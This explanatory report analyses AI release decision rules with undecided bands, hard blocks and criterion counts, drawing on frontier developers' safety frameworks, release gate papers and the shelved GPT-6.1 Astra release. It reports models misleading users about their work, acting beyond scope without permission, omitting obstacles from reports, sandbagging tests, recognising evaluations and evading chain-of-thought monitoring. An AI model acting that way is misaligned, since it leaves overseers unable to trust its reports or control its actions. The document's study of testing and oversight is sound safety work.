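# Decision rules with an undecided middle band for approving AI releases

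## What an undecided band is and where it arises in AI releases

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test each new model for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release it. Suppose a developer checks a model against 12 requirements and the model passes 7. The developer would approve the release under a simple-majority rule and reject it under a rule that requires all 12 passes. A rule with two cutoffs, such as approval at 9 or more passes and rejection at 4 or fewer, gives no verdict on this model.

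Each of the 12 requirements is a *criterion*, which the developer records as passed or failed. The rule approves a release if the number of passed criteria is at least the *approve cutoff* (9 here) and rejects it if the number is no higher than the *reject cutoff* (4 here). Results from 5 to 8 form the *undecided band*. Such a rule may also contain a *hard block*, a criterion whose failure stops the release regardless of the other results. For example, a developer might refuse to release any model that gives real help with biological weapons, even if it passes the other 11 criteria.

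Anyone who writes a rule with an undecided band accepts in advance that some results won't settle whether a model is dangerous, and must still choose what happens to a model in that band. The developer could treat the danger as real, wait for more evidence, or leave the decision to responsible people in the company or to someone outside it.

### How a developer reaches a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the usual steps most clearly. It is the company's policy on harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sets *capability thresholds*, which describe levels of dangerous ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. *Safeguards* are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access and security. OpenAI has two thresholds,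 High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and requires them during development as well if the model reaches Critical.

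OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets an indicative threshold for each in advance, a score which suggests that the model may have reached the capability being tested. The results, with any caveats about their reliability, go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. A model that has crossed a threshold also gets a Safeguards Report. This lists each way the harm could occur and the measures against it, with evidence on how well those measures work and an estimate of the remaining risk. The SAG makes its recommendation, and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee.

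Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows a similar order: early tests, an assessment of the risk without safeguards, the safeguards themselves, an assessment of the remaining risk, and a decision on whether that risk is acceptable. Public release is the last of several gates. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research in sealed-off computing environments to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside users. OpenAI says it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. While held back, a model is neither approved nor finally rejected.

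### A high score can count against release

A high score on a test of dangerous ability counts against release, because a model that solves most of the problems in a hacking exercise may be able to hack real systems. "Passing" such a test can mean scoring high or scoring low, depending on the document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, notes that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. "Passing" there means doing well at the dangerous task. In the example of the 12 criteria, a model passes by scoring low, because the criterion is that it stays below the threshold.

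OpenAI's remark also explains why so many results end up in the middle. Suppose a test is easy enough that any model with the dangerous ability would pass it. A model that fails despite a proper attempt to bring out its best performance probably lacks the ability, but one that passes may have the ability or only some of the skills it requires. For example, a model might answer questions about laboratory faults very well and still be unable to guide a novice through the whole process of making a weapon. *Ruling out* means showing with enough confidence that a model has not reached a capability threshold. Showing that it has reached one requires separate evidence, and a developer can finish a round of tests without having shown either.

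### Three questions that the evidence can leave open

**Does the model have the dangerous ability?** In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, based on internal test results and expert assessments. It then gathered more evidence and ran more tests. The question stayed publicly open for 25 days, until *Path to Astra* (1 September), in which OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. This meant that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

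Extra testing will not always resolve the uncertainty. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks), since a determined attacker would do much the same. Even so, the company treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to elicit its abilities. Test results may also be unreliable because of *sandbagging*, in which a model performs differently under test than in real use. In that case, OpenAI aims to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper bound.

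Developers can allow for such errors with a *safety margin*, a distance kept between a measured result and the limit. Google does this with "alert thresholds", which are designed to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level (Google's term for its main kind of capability threshold) before the next full assessment. A model that reaches an alert threshold may still be below the critical level, so Google then assesses how close it is. Google may add safeguards, or it may move the alert threshold if the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This is fairly close to a rule with two cutoffs, although the band lies on a scale of ability rather than a count of criteria passed.

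**Do the safeguards suffice?** A developer may be sure that a model is dangerous but unsure whether its safeguards work. Under OpenAI's framework, the company might argue that users cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses and withstands *jailbreaks*, prompts written to defeat its refusals. It might instead argue that monitoring would catch a malicious user before the harm grew too large, or that only trustworthy people have access. To test the first argument, a developer can hire attackers and measure how often they succeed for a given amount of effort. If they fail, the developer learns something about attackers with similar skill and time, but less about a patient attacker using a method nobody has tried.

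OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally state no level of assurance. The objection has some force, because if a company has not decided how sure it must be, an outsider cannot tell whether a safeguard has met the standard or the company has just not yet managed to break it. Google concedes that its own assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

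**Does the model behave as intended?** A *misaligned* model, one that acts against what its developer intends, could cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI lists several kinds of evidence that might reassure it, such as testers trying and failing to provoke deception, the model following instructions consistently in large-scale use, and monitors catching what a deliberately hostile agent does in trials. This evidence is harder to interpret than a score on a hacking exercise because good behaviour in tests may not carry over to other settings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it cannot make guarantees about a technology that may be increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

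The strength of the evidence on behaviour also depends on how much of the model's reasoning its developer can follow. OpenAI gives the example of a model that intends to cheat. A monitor can detect that intention if the model states it in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Otherwise, the monitor can check only the model's actions, so a clean record is weaker evidence.

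Doubt about one of these questions can create doubt about the others. A model that clearly lacks the dangerous ability needs no special safeguards against its misuse, and Google accepts a model for that reason alone if it has reached none of Google's thresholds. If the developer is unsure whether the model has the ability, it also does not know whether the safeguards have to meet the higher standard. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows that even a rule without any count can leave a gap here. Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment. Under a literal reading, a model just short of a threshold met neither condition.

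### An undecided verdict and a medium risk

Not knowing how dangerous a model is differs from judging it somewhat dangerous, as an older OpenAI policy helps to show. In the first, "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. It could deploy only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored High or below.

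Medium was therefore a verdict, and it allowed deployment. In cybersecurity it meant that the model made attackers markedly more productive at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time they needed. One way to reach High was to find valuable weaknesses in well-defended targets and show how to exploit them, all without human help. Once a developer knows that a model is at Medium, further tests should only confirm the rating. A developer who cannot tell whether the model is at Medium or High is still undecided, and under the 2023 rule the decision to deploy depended on that difference. Doubt between Low and Medium would not have affected the decision, because OpenAI could deploy the model either way.

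Version 2, of April 2025, dropped the Low and Medium levels because, OpenAI explained, they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. Intermediate levels have since appeared in other documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers of risk, and the middle tier in cybersecurity describes a model that removes bottlenecks for small organisations that want to scale up their attacks. In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that arise below its critical levels. These levels also describe what a model can do, so a developer can be quite certain that a model belongs in the middle tier, or quite unsure whether it belongs there or in the top one.

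### Whether any developer counts criteria

A search of published frameworks in 2026 found none in which a developer compares the number of criteria a model passes with separate cutoffs for approval and rejection. The evidence is firmest for OpenAI, whose two current documents contain no such rule. The company decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It also has five criteria, including that a harm is plausible, measurable and severe, but uses them to choose which dangers to track, and a danger must meet all five. In Google's framework, the rules for accepting risk depend on which capability levels a model has reached and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold.

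The evidence for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI is indirect. It comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR finds that most of the policies describe dangerous capability thresholds, which companies compare with test results to see whether a model has crossed one. This differs from counting passes, but such a broad comparison could miss a counting rule in a single company's policy.

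The finding may also soon be out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. The search found no published version of the framework later than the second.

OpenAI's 2023 policy was closer to a set of hard blocks than to a count, since a rise in any one risk category was enough to trigger the company's commitments, even if the others stayed low. A count would also require a settled list of criteria, and Anthropic says it currently can't specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold.

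## Counting criteria with two cutoffs, or requiring every one to pass

Suppose a model passes *K* of *n* criteria. Under the rule with two cutoffs, the developer approves the release if *K* is at least the approve cutoff *a*, rejects it if *K* is at most the reject cutoff *r*, and otherwise leaves it undecided. In the example with 12 criteria, *a* is 9 and *r* is 4. If *r* is one less than *a*, there is no undecided band. A simple majority works this way (*a* = 7, *r* = 6), and so does a rule that requires all 12 passes (*a* = 12, *r* = 11).

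### What "a minority rejects" can mean

A policy might state such a rule in words, for example that a large majority of the criteria is enough to approve a model and a minority is enough to reject it. The second half can be read in two ways. The developer might reject a model that passes only a minority of the criteria, in which case a reject cutoff of 4 leaves models with 5 to 8 passes undecided. Or a minority of failures might be enough for rejection. Five failures out of 12 are a minority, so the developer would reject every model with 7 passes or fewer. Since 9 passes are enough for approval, only a model with exactly 8 would remain undecided.

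The developer would therefore leave a model with 7 passes undecided under the first reading and reject it under the second. A policy that gives both cutoffs as numbers of passes avoids the problem.

To compare the rules, suppose that a model passes each criterion with the same probability *p*, and that the results are *independent*, meaning that knowing one result doesn't change the probabilities of the others. The probability of exactly *k* passes is then C(12, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *k*), where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* criteria out of 12. Adding up these probabilities gives the share of models that each rule would approve, reject or leave undecided.

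| Rule for 12 criteria | Approved at *p* = 0.5 | Undecided | Rejected | Approved at *p* = 0.8 | Undecided | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (approve at 7) | 38.7% | none | 61.3% | 98.1% | none | 1.9% |
| Approve at 9, reject at 4 | 7.3% | 73.3% | 19.4% | 79.5% | 20.5% | 0.06% |
| Approve at 9, reject at 7 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 80.6% | 79.5% | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| All 12 must pass | 0.02% | none | 99.98% | 6.9% | none | 93.1% |

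A model at *p* = 0.5 is as likely to fail each criterion as to pass it, and a simple majority rule would still approve more than a third of such models. An approval cutoff of 9 reduces this to 7.3%, with or without an undecided band. The band only affects models with 5 to 8 passes, which would otherwise be rejected automatically. But at *p* = 0.5, nearly three quarters of models fall in this range, and someone has to decide on them by other means.

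At *p* = 0.8, the rule with the wide band rejects about 1 model in 1,700 and leaves a fifth of the models undecided. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how much harm a wrong approval, a wrong rejection and a delay would each cause, and a developer could derive the cutoffs from those harms.

### Tests that fail together

All of these figures assume that the criteria give independent results, which is rarely true of real tests. At the opposite extreme, the results are perfectly correlated, so a model passes either all 12 criteria or none. At *p* = 0.5, the developer would then approve half of the models and reject the other half. No model would land in the undecided band, even though half of the models would still pass each criterion.

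Partial overlap between tests has a similar but milder effect. Suppose the 12 tests fall into four groups of three, and the tests within a group always agree. *K* can then only be 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12. At *p* = 0.5, the rule approves 31% of models, rejects 31% and leaves 38% undecided. The developer has 12 results but only four separate pieces of information, and it approves more than four times as many of these models as it would with 12 independent tests.

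Counting passes protects less well when the tests tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a developer approves any model that passes at least 9 of 12 tests, and each test has a 30% chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests err independently, the developer will approve a dangerous model only about once in 600 cases. If they all err together, it will do so 30% of the time. The 12 tests are then no better than one, but a report of "12 out of 12" looks much more convincing than a single pass.

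Using a single AI model to score many tests is a likely source of shared error. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two such judges could spot unsupported answers among 1,200 that AI systems had written from supplied documents. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, GPT-4o scored the supported one higher about 78% of the time. The cheaper GPT-4.1-nano did so about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its output was well formed and came with plausible explanations, so a developer would not have noticed the weakness without checking against known answers. Even GPT-4o ranged from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on its best dataset. These percentages are approximate because the benchmark's labels came from other language models, which had been calibrated against human annotations. If a developer used the cheaper judge for all 12 criteria,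 its mistakes could affect every one of them.

Sandbagging is another possible source of shared error, because a model that recognises one test may recognise them all. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *system card* (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. OpenAI found that this model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that it also held back in tests of biological skill, because OpenAI's high-level biological tests showed a slight fall in ability while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Different test designs could also explain the gap. If thezvi is right, sandbagging would have made the model look safer on several criteria at once.

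The same reasoning applies to safeguards. OpenAI says it uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. This works to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. For example, a model that acts outside its limits and hides its reasoning has defeated two layers, alignment and part of the monitoring. According to the same system card, in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

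A developer could group overlapping tests and count each group once. It would need to know which tests tend to fail together, and results from a handful of earlier models are weak evidence of that. It could also choose tests that rely on different methods, such as an automated benchmark, a trial with human users and an attack by outside experts.

### Why count at all

The main argument for a count is that no single faulty test can decide the outcome. Suppose a safe model takes 12 tests, each with an independent 5% chance of failing it by mistake. The model would get through only 54% of the time if the developer required all 12 passes, but 99.8% of the time if the developer required at least 9.

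Requiring a model to pass every test also discourages developers from testing carefully. With 30 such tests instead of 12, a safe model would pass them all only 21% of the time. The developer would have a reason to run fewer tests, or to repeat a failed test until the model passed. Repeating a test is harmless when the failure was a mistake, but it also gives a dangerous model more chances to pass. If a test misses the danger 30% of the time, a dangerous model has a 51% chance of passing at least once in two independent attempts.

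The argument against counting is that passes on other criteria can outweigh a fatal failure. With an approve cutoff of 9 out of 12, a model may fail any three criteria. A pure count would therefore approve a model that gives real help with biological weapons, as long as it passed at least 9 of the other 11 criteria.

Giving the important criterion extra weight does not really solve this. Suppose the biological weapons criterion counts for three points and the other 11 criteria count for one each. A model that fails only the biological weapons criterion scores 11 out of 14, so to be sure of stopping it, the developer must set the cutoff for approval above 11. No model can then reach the cutoff without passing that criterion, which makes it a requirement for approval, and it would be simpler to state it as one.

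A mixed rule includes hard blocks, which are criteria a model must pass regardless of how it does on the others. The developer checks the hard blocks first and applies the two cutoffs only to a model that passes them all. Requiring every criterion to pass is the special case in which every criterion is a hard block.

Suppose two of the 12 criteria are hard blocks, and a safe model again has a 95% chance of passing each test. The developer approves it 90.2% of the time, compared with 54% when every criterion must pass and 99.8% under the pure count. Almost all of the wrong rejections come from the two hard blocks, since failing either one stops the release, so it makes sense to put the most effort into making those tests accurate. If a safe model passed each of these two tests 99% of the time, the developer would approve it 97.9% of the time.

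A hard block is also only as reliable as the test behind it. If the test for biological weapons misses the danger 30% of the time, a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing. The developer could instead use three independent tests and reject a model that fails any of them. All three would miss the danger only 2.7% of the time. But if each test wrongly fails 5% of safe models, the three together would wrongly stop a safe model 14% of the time. The developer therefore has to choose again, within each hard block, between counting passes and requiring every test to pass.

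Neither form of the rule covers a test that gives no clear result. Counting requires each criterion to be recorded as a pass or a failure, and "we could not rule it out" is neither. If the developer drops such a criterion from the list or treats it as a pass, weak evidence makes approval easier.

### Release gates in the literature

Four recent papers describe a *release gate*, a fixed procedure that turns test results into a release decision. None describes how a frontier developer decides whether to release a new model. One paper is theoretical and another is a proposal. The other two include working software and some tests, but give only weak evidence for the decision rule itself.

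The strictest approach is to release a system only if everyone with a say finds it acceptable. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) study this rule mathematically in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*. Each stakeholder has a minimum standard and answers only yes or no to a proposal. The proposal can be a mixture, such as a service that sends 90% of its traffic to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a safer one. In an example with three options and three stakeholders, each option alone is unacceptable to at least one stakeholder, but all three accept a mixture of 25%, 60% and 15%. The paper's algorithms either find an acceptable mixture or prove that none exists. If none exists, Choo and colleagues argue that the developer should add safeguards or safer ways of running the system instead of searching further.

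This result relies on stakeholders judging a mixture by its average. That is reasonable for criteria such as the rate of wrong answers, but it works badly for help with weapons, because an attacker who reaches the safer model can keep asking until the service sends the request to the risky one.

Choo and colleagues also consider relaxing unanimity and looking for the mixture that the largest number of stakeholders accept. This is harder to compute than a mixture everyone accepts, because the developer must work out whom to leave dissatisfied. They show that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases as it grows, even if the developer knows everyone's exact standard. A developer who only wants to count how many standards one finished model meets does not face this difficulty.

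The paper cites documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and others as examples of processes in which one failed critical check stops deployment. OpenAI's process is looser than this suggests, because it relies on holistic judgment.

**A minimum on every dimension.** *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that an AI system should need a certificate for each use, much as an aircraft needs one to fly. An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk uses, the system must reach the threshold on all five, and where human safety is at stake, so must the lower end of each confidence interval. The proposal allows a weighted total, in which a good score can make up for a bad one, only for low-risk administrative uses.

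Saparning adds a third outcome between approval and denial, "approved with conditions", such as extra logging or a mandatory human veto. But the formula produces only approval or denial, so it does not specify when to approve with conditions. Saparning also defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet requires a score above the threshold. Taken literally, this would make more dangerous systems more likely to pass. A higher score is presumably meant to indicate lower risk, but a regulator would have to settle this before using the formula.

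**An average with hard blocks.** *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a score for *agents*, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. It combines four scores out of 100: behaviour in tests, the quality of the agent's instructions and tools, compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over the agent. The combined score is their geometric mean, which with equal weights is the fourth root of their product. A single weak score lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. Scores of 90, 90, 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of about 52.

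Since strong scores can still partly make up for a weak one, Bousetouane adds hard blocks for problems such as prohibited uses and critical safety failures. A hard block caps the score at 64, just below the 65 that an agent needs for a positive verdict. Agents scoring from 65 to just under 85 are "ready with caveats", and those at 85 or above are "ready". The software also reports the score before the cap, so a team whose agent is blocked can see whether new versions are improving.

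Bousetouane, who works for the company behind the tool, tested it on 12 set-ups that combined three language models, two fields (healthcare and finance) and either poor or good instructions. Each set-up got its score from 25 test turns and then took a separate 10-turn exam, which eight failed and four passed. In 31 of the 32 possible pairs of a failing and a passing set-up, the failing one had the lower score, and in the remaining pair the two tied.

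The published numbers weaken this apparently strong support for the combined score. All four set-ups that passed the exam had scored at least 96 for behaviour, and none of the eight that failed had scored above 53. The behaviour score alone would have separated them perfectly, although the paper reports that it did much worse than the combined score. The cap on hard-blocked agents made no difference either, because all six already scored below 57, so the data provide little evidence about whether hard blocks help.

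The middle band is more informative. Of the three set-ups that scored between 65 and 85, two failed the exam. Three cases can't establish much, but they show the danger of giving a middle band a reassuring name. A company that read "ready with caveats" as permission to release with restrictions would have released two agents that went on to fail the exam.

**Block, review or promote.** Zeloni and colleagues built their gate for systems that answer questions from a company's own documents, and an IT consulting firm uses it in its client work. Each test case gets one of four outcomes. The gate blocks a case if the system fails one of a fixed list of critical checks, for example by leaking personal data. A less serious failure sends the case to manual review. A case with no results is "not evaluable", and a case with no failure that counts is marked "promote", meaning ready for release.

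One blocked case blocks the whole version, and one case in review sends the version to a person. A system that does well in 199 cases and has one minor failure in the 200th therefore goes to review. The middle outcome here depends on how serious the failures are, whereas in a rule with two cutoffs it depends on how many there are. Missing results can never lead to approval, and the other two scoring systems are similarly strict. Saparning would deny approval or send the case to a human, and Bousetouane marks the agent as incomplete and holds back its release.

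The gate's second part compares a new version with the old one and does use two cutoffs. It estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 percentage points lower. Under the stricter of two settings, it blocks the new version if this probability is at least 80%, sends it to review if the probability is at least 40% but below 80%, and promotes it otherwise.

Zeloni and colleagues tested this part only on simulated results, with between 20 and 200 cases per version. When the new version was truly 5 points worse, the gate promoted it in 22% to 35% of runs, depending on the number of cases. A simple rule that allowed any observed drop of up to 3 points promoted it in 29% to 42%. The gate's extra caution also held back 24% to 49% of versions that were no worse.

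The benefit depended heavily on the lower cutoff. With the other setting, which sends a version to review only at 50%, the gate promoted 30% to 44% of the worse versions and so had no clear advantage over the simple rule. Much of the protection came from the review band. With 200 cases, the stricter setting blocked 36% of the worse versions and sent another 42% to human reviewers. The simulation did not include reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of the versions sent to them they would have stopped.

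### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's recent decision to hold back a model shows why it matters whether a release rule counts failed criteria or blocks on any single failure. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable public model planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

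The model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* and other outlets reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. In other respects it was better than the model it was meant to replace. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* lists better writing, more success with complex jobs and less "laziness", OpenAI's word for giving up before a task is finished.

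Jain's statement didn't list criteria or scores, so we can only estimate what a count would have done under various assumptions. If the five areas in the press reports were the whole list, the model would have passed three and failed two, and a simple majority would have approved it. If OpenAI had 12 criteria, including one for scope and one for honest reporting, and the model failed only those two, the rule with cutoffs at 9 and 4 would also have approved it. If either of those two criteria was a hard block, OpenAI would have rejected the model.

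The result also depends on how finely the developer divides its criteria. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three tests under obeying restrictions and two under avoiding deception of users. If those five tests were five of the 12 criteria, and GPT-6.1 Astra had failed all of them, it would have had 7 passes instead of 10 for the same behaviour. The developer would have left it undecided under the first reading of "a minority rejects" and turned it down under the second. This is a serious weakness of counting, because whoever draws up the list can change the verdict by splitting or merging criteria.

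A count would also have missed the trade-off Jain described between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task gets difficult. An agent that often stops to ask for permission will finish fewer tasks and look lazier than one that never does. If a new version gains a pass for persistence and loses one for scope, its *K* stays the same, so under a count, the two versions would be equally fit for release. OpenAI evidently did not think the improvement made up for the loss.

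It is also hard to define a pass for staying within scope. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the earlier model, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out simulated cyberattacks significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). A developer that records a single pass or failure for "scope" has to choose between conflicting results like these, or combine them, before it counts passes and failures.

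The standard also depended on how the model would be used. According to AFP, Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. The same test results could therefore be good enough for internal use but not for release.

The next release makes it less likely that OpenAI treats every decline in honest reporting as a hard block. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the system card passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals in response.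 Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was investigating the cause of the omissions.

A rule against releasing any model that reports its work less honestly than its predecessor would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra as well. OpenAI may have a fixed limit that GPT-6.1 Astra missed and GPT-6.2 Astra met. It may instead have judged that GPT-6.2 Astra's omissions were less serious than the earlier model's failings, or that they mattered less in a model that stayed within its scope. The second explanation fits better with the "holistic judgment" in OpenAI's framework, but the public evidence is compatible with both.

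## The view that an unresolved danger should be treated as present

When a cautious developer cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it can treat the criterion as failed and act as if the model has that ability.

### Why doubt should count against the model

The argument for this view is that a developer may contribute to thousands of deaths if it releases a dangerous model without safeguards, whereas putting safeguards on a harmless model loses it time and money and annoys some users, but can be reversed. Because the possible harm from omitting safeguards is so much larger, they are justified even if the danger is fairly unlikely. Adding them later is a poor substitute, because anyone who has already obtained working instructions for a weapon will still have those instructions.

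Treating an unresolved danger as present also gives developers a reason to test well, because weak testing leaves more dangers unresolved and so requires more safeguards. If unresolved dangers were treated as absent, a developer could win approval by running few or weak tests.

Under this view, a model in the undecided band gets conditional approval. The developer releases it with the protections required for a model known to have the dangerous ability, or holds it back until those protections are ready.

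To apply such a rule, the developer has to know which dangers it failed to rule out, not just how many criteria the model passed. A model that passes 7 of 12 criteria needs filters on biological topics if the open question is biology, but limits on who can use it for hacking if the open question is hacking.

OpenAI follows this practice, although version 2 of its Preparedness Framework does not list it among the possible verdicts. Under that framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's abilities and can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The framework also commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even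 without direct evidence that they had.

### Two precautionary ratings in biology

Anthropic treated an unresolved danger as present with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. At the time, it sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed this threshold. But it could no longer rule out that possibility, as it had done for all its earlier models.

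In one of the tests, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, participants with only the internet scored about 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored about 63%, roughly 2.5 times as much. This is a large gain, but the test measured only written plans and could not show whether the same people would have succeeded in a laboratory.

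Anthropic released the model with classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers in real time for a narrow set of weapons topics. It also tightened security around the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. For example, it limited how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic raised its precautions by only one level, since it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Opus 4. It also ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released on the same day.

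Anthropic called the decision provisional and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It kept ASL-3 protections for later Opus models, so the question of whether Opus 4 was below the threshold lost most of its practical importance before anyone publicly answered it.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and uses tools to carry out tasks. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI had already set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but rated it High as a precaution. The safeguards for ChatGPT agent included a two-stage monitor, in which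 a fast classifier picked out biological content and a reasoning model then judged whether it was dangerous.

More than a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI was still treating its much more capable GPT-6 Astra as High in biology on precautionary grounds. It said that further laboratory studies with human participants might change this conclusion.

The argument about incentives has a weakness because doubt gives a developer a reason to test well only while the safeguards are a burden. Once the developer has built them and applies them to every new model, it can gain little from an expensive laboratory trial except permission to remove them.

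### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI again planned ahead in cybersecurity. In December 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that the company was assuming new models could reach the High risk level and was preparing layered safeguards. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High. According to the model's system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold but couldn't rule it out.

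The tests for High in this period included capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model hunts for hidden strings in deliberately insecure systems, and CVE-Bench, which uses known weaknesses in real software. A high score on these tests does not show that the model could carry out a complete operation against a reasonably defended target. By September, OpenAI had retired both tests because newer models scored so close to the maximum that the results were no longer informative.

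OpenAI responded to the High rating with monitoring and a "trusted access" programme that let vetted users do more security work than the general public. It did not publicly settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, and in September it still described it as a model it had "treated as" High. OpenAI said it had assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. As with Opus 4, newer models came out before the question about the earlier one was publicly settled.

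GPT-6 Astra is the only one of the four cases in which the developer publicly resolved the doubt. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, after a few days of tests. It required isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

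The first of the later tests that OpenAI described was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the result was hard to interpret because Astra had probably seen some of these flaws in training. OpenAI found that in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that.

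OpenAI then built a set of 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, OpenAI reported, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that let it run commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to move from an ordinary user account to full control.

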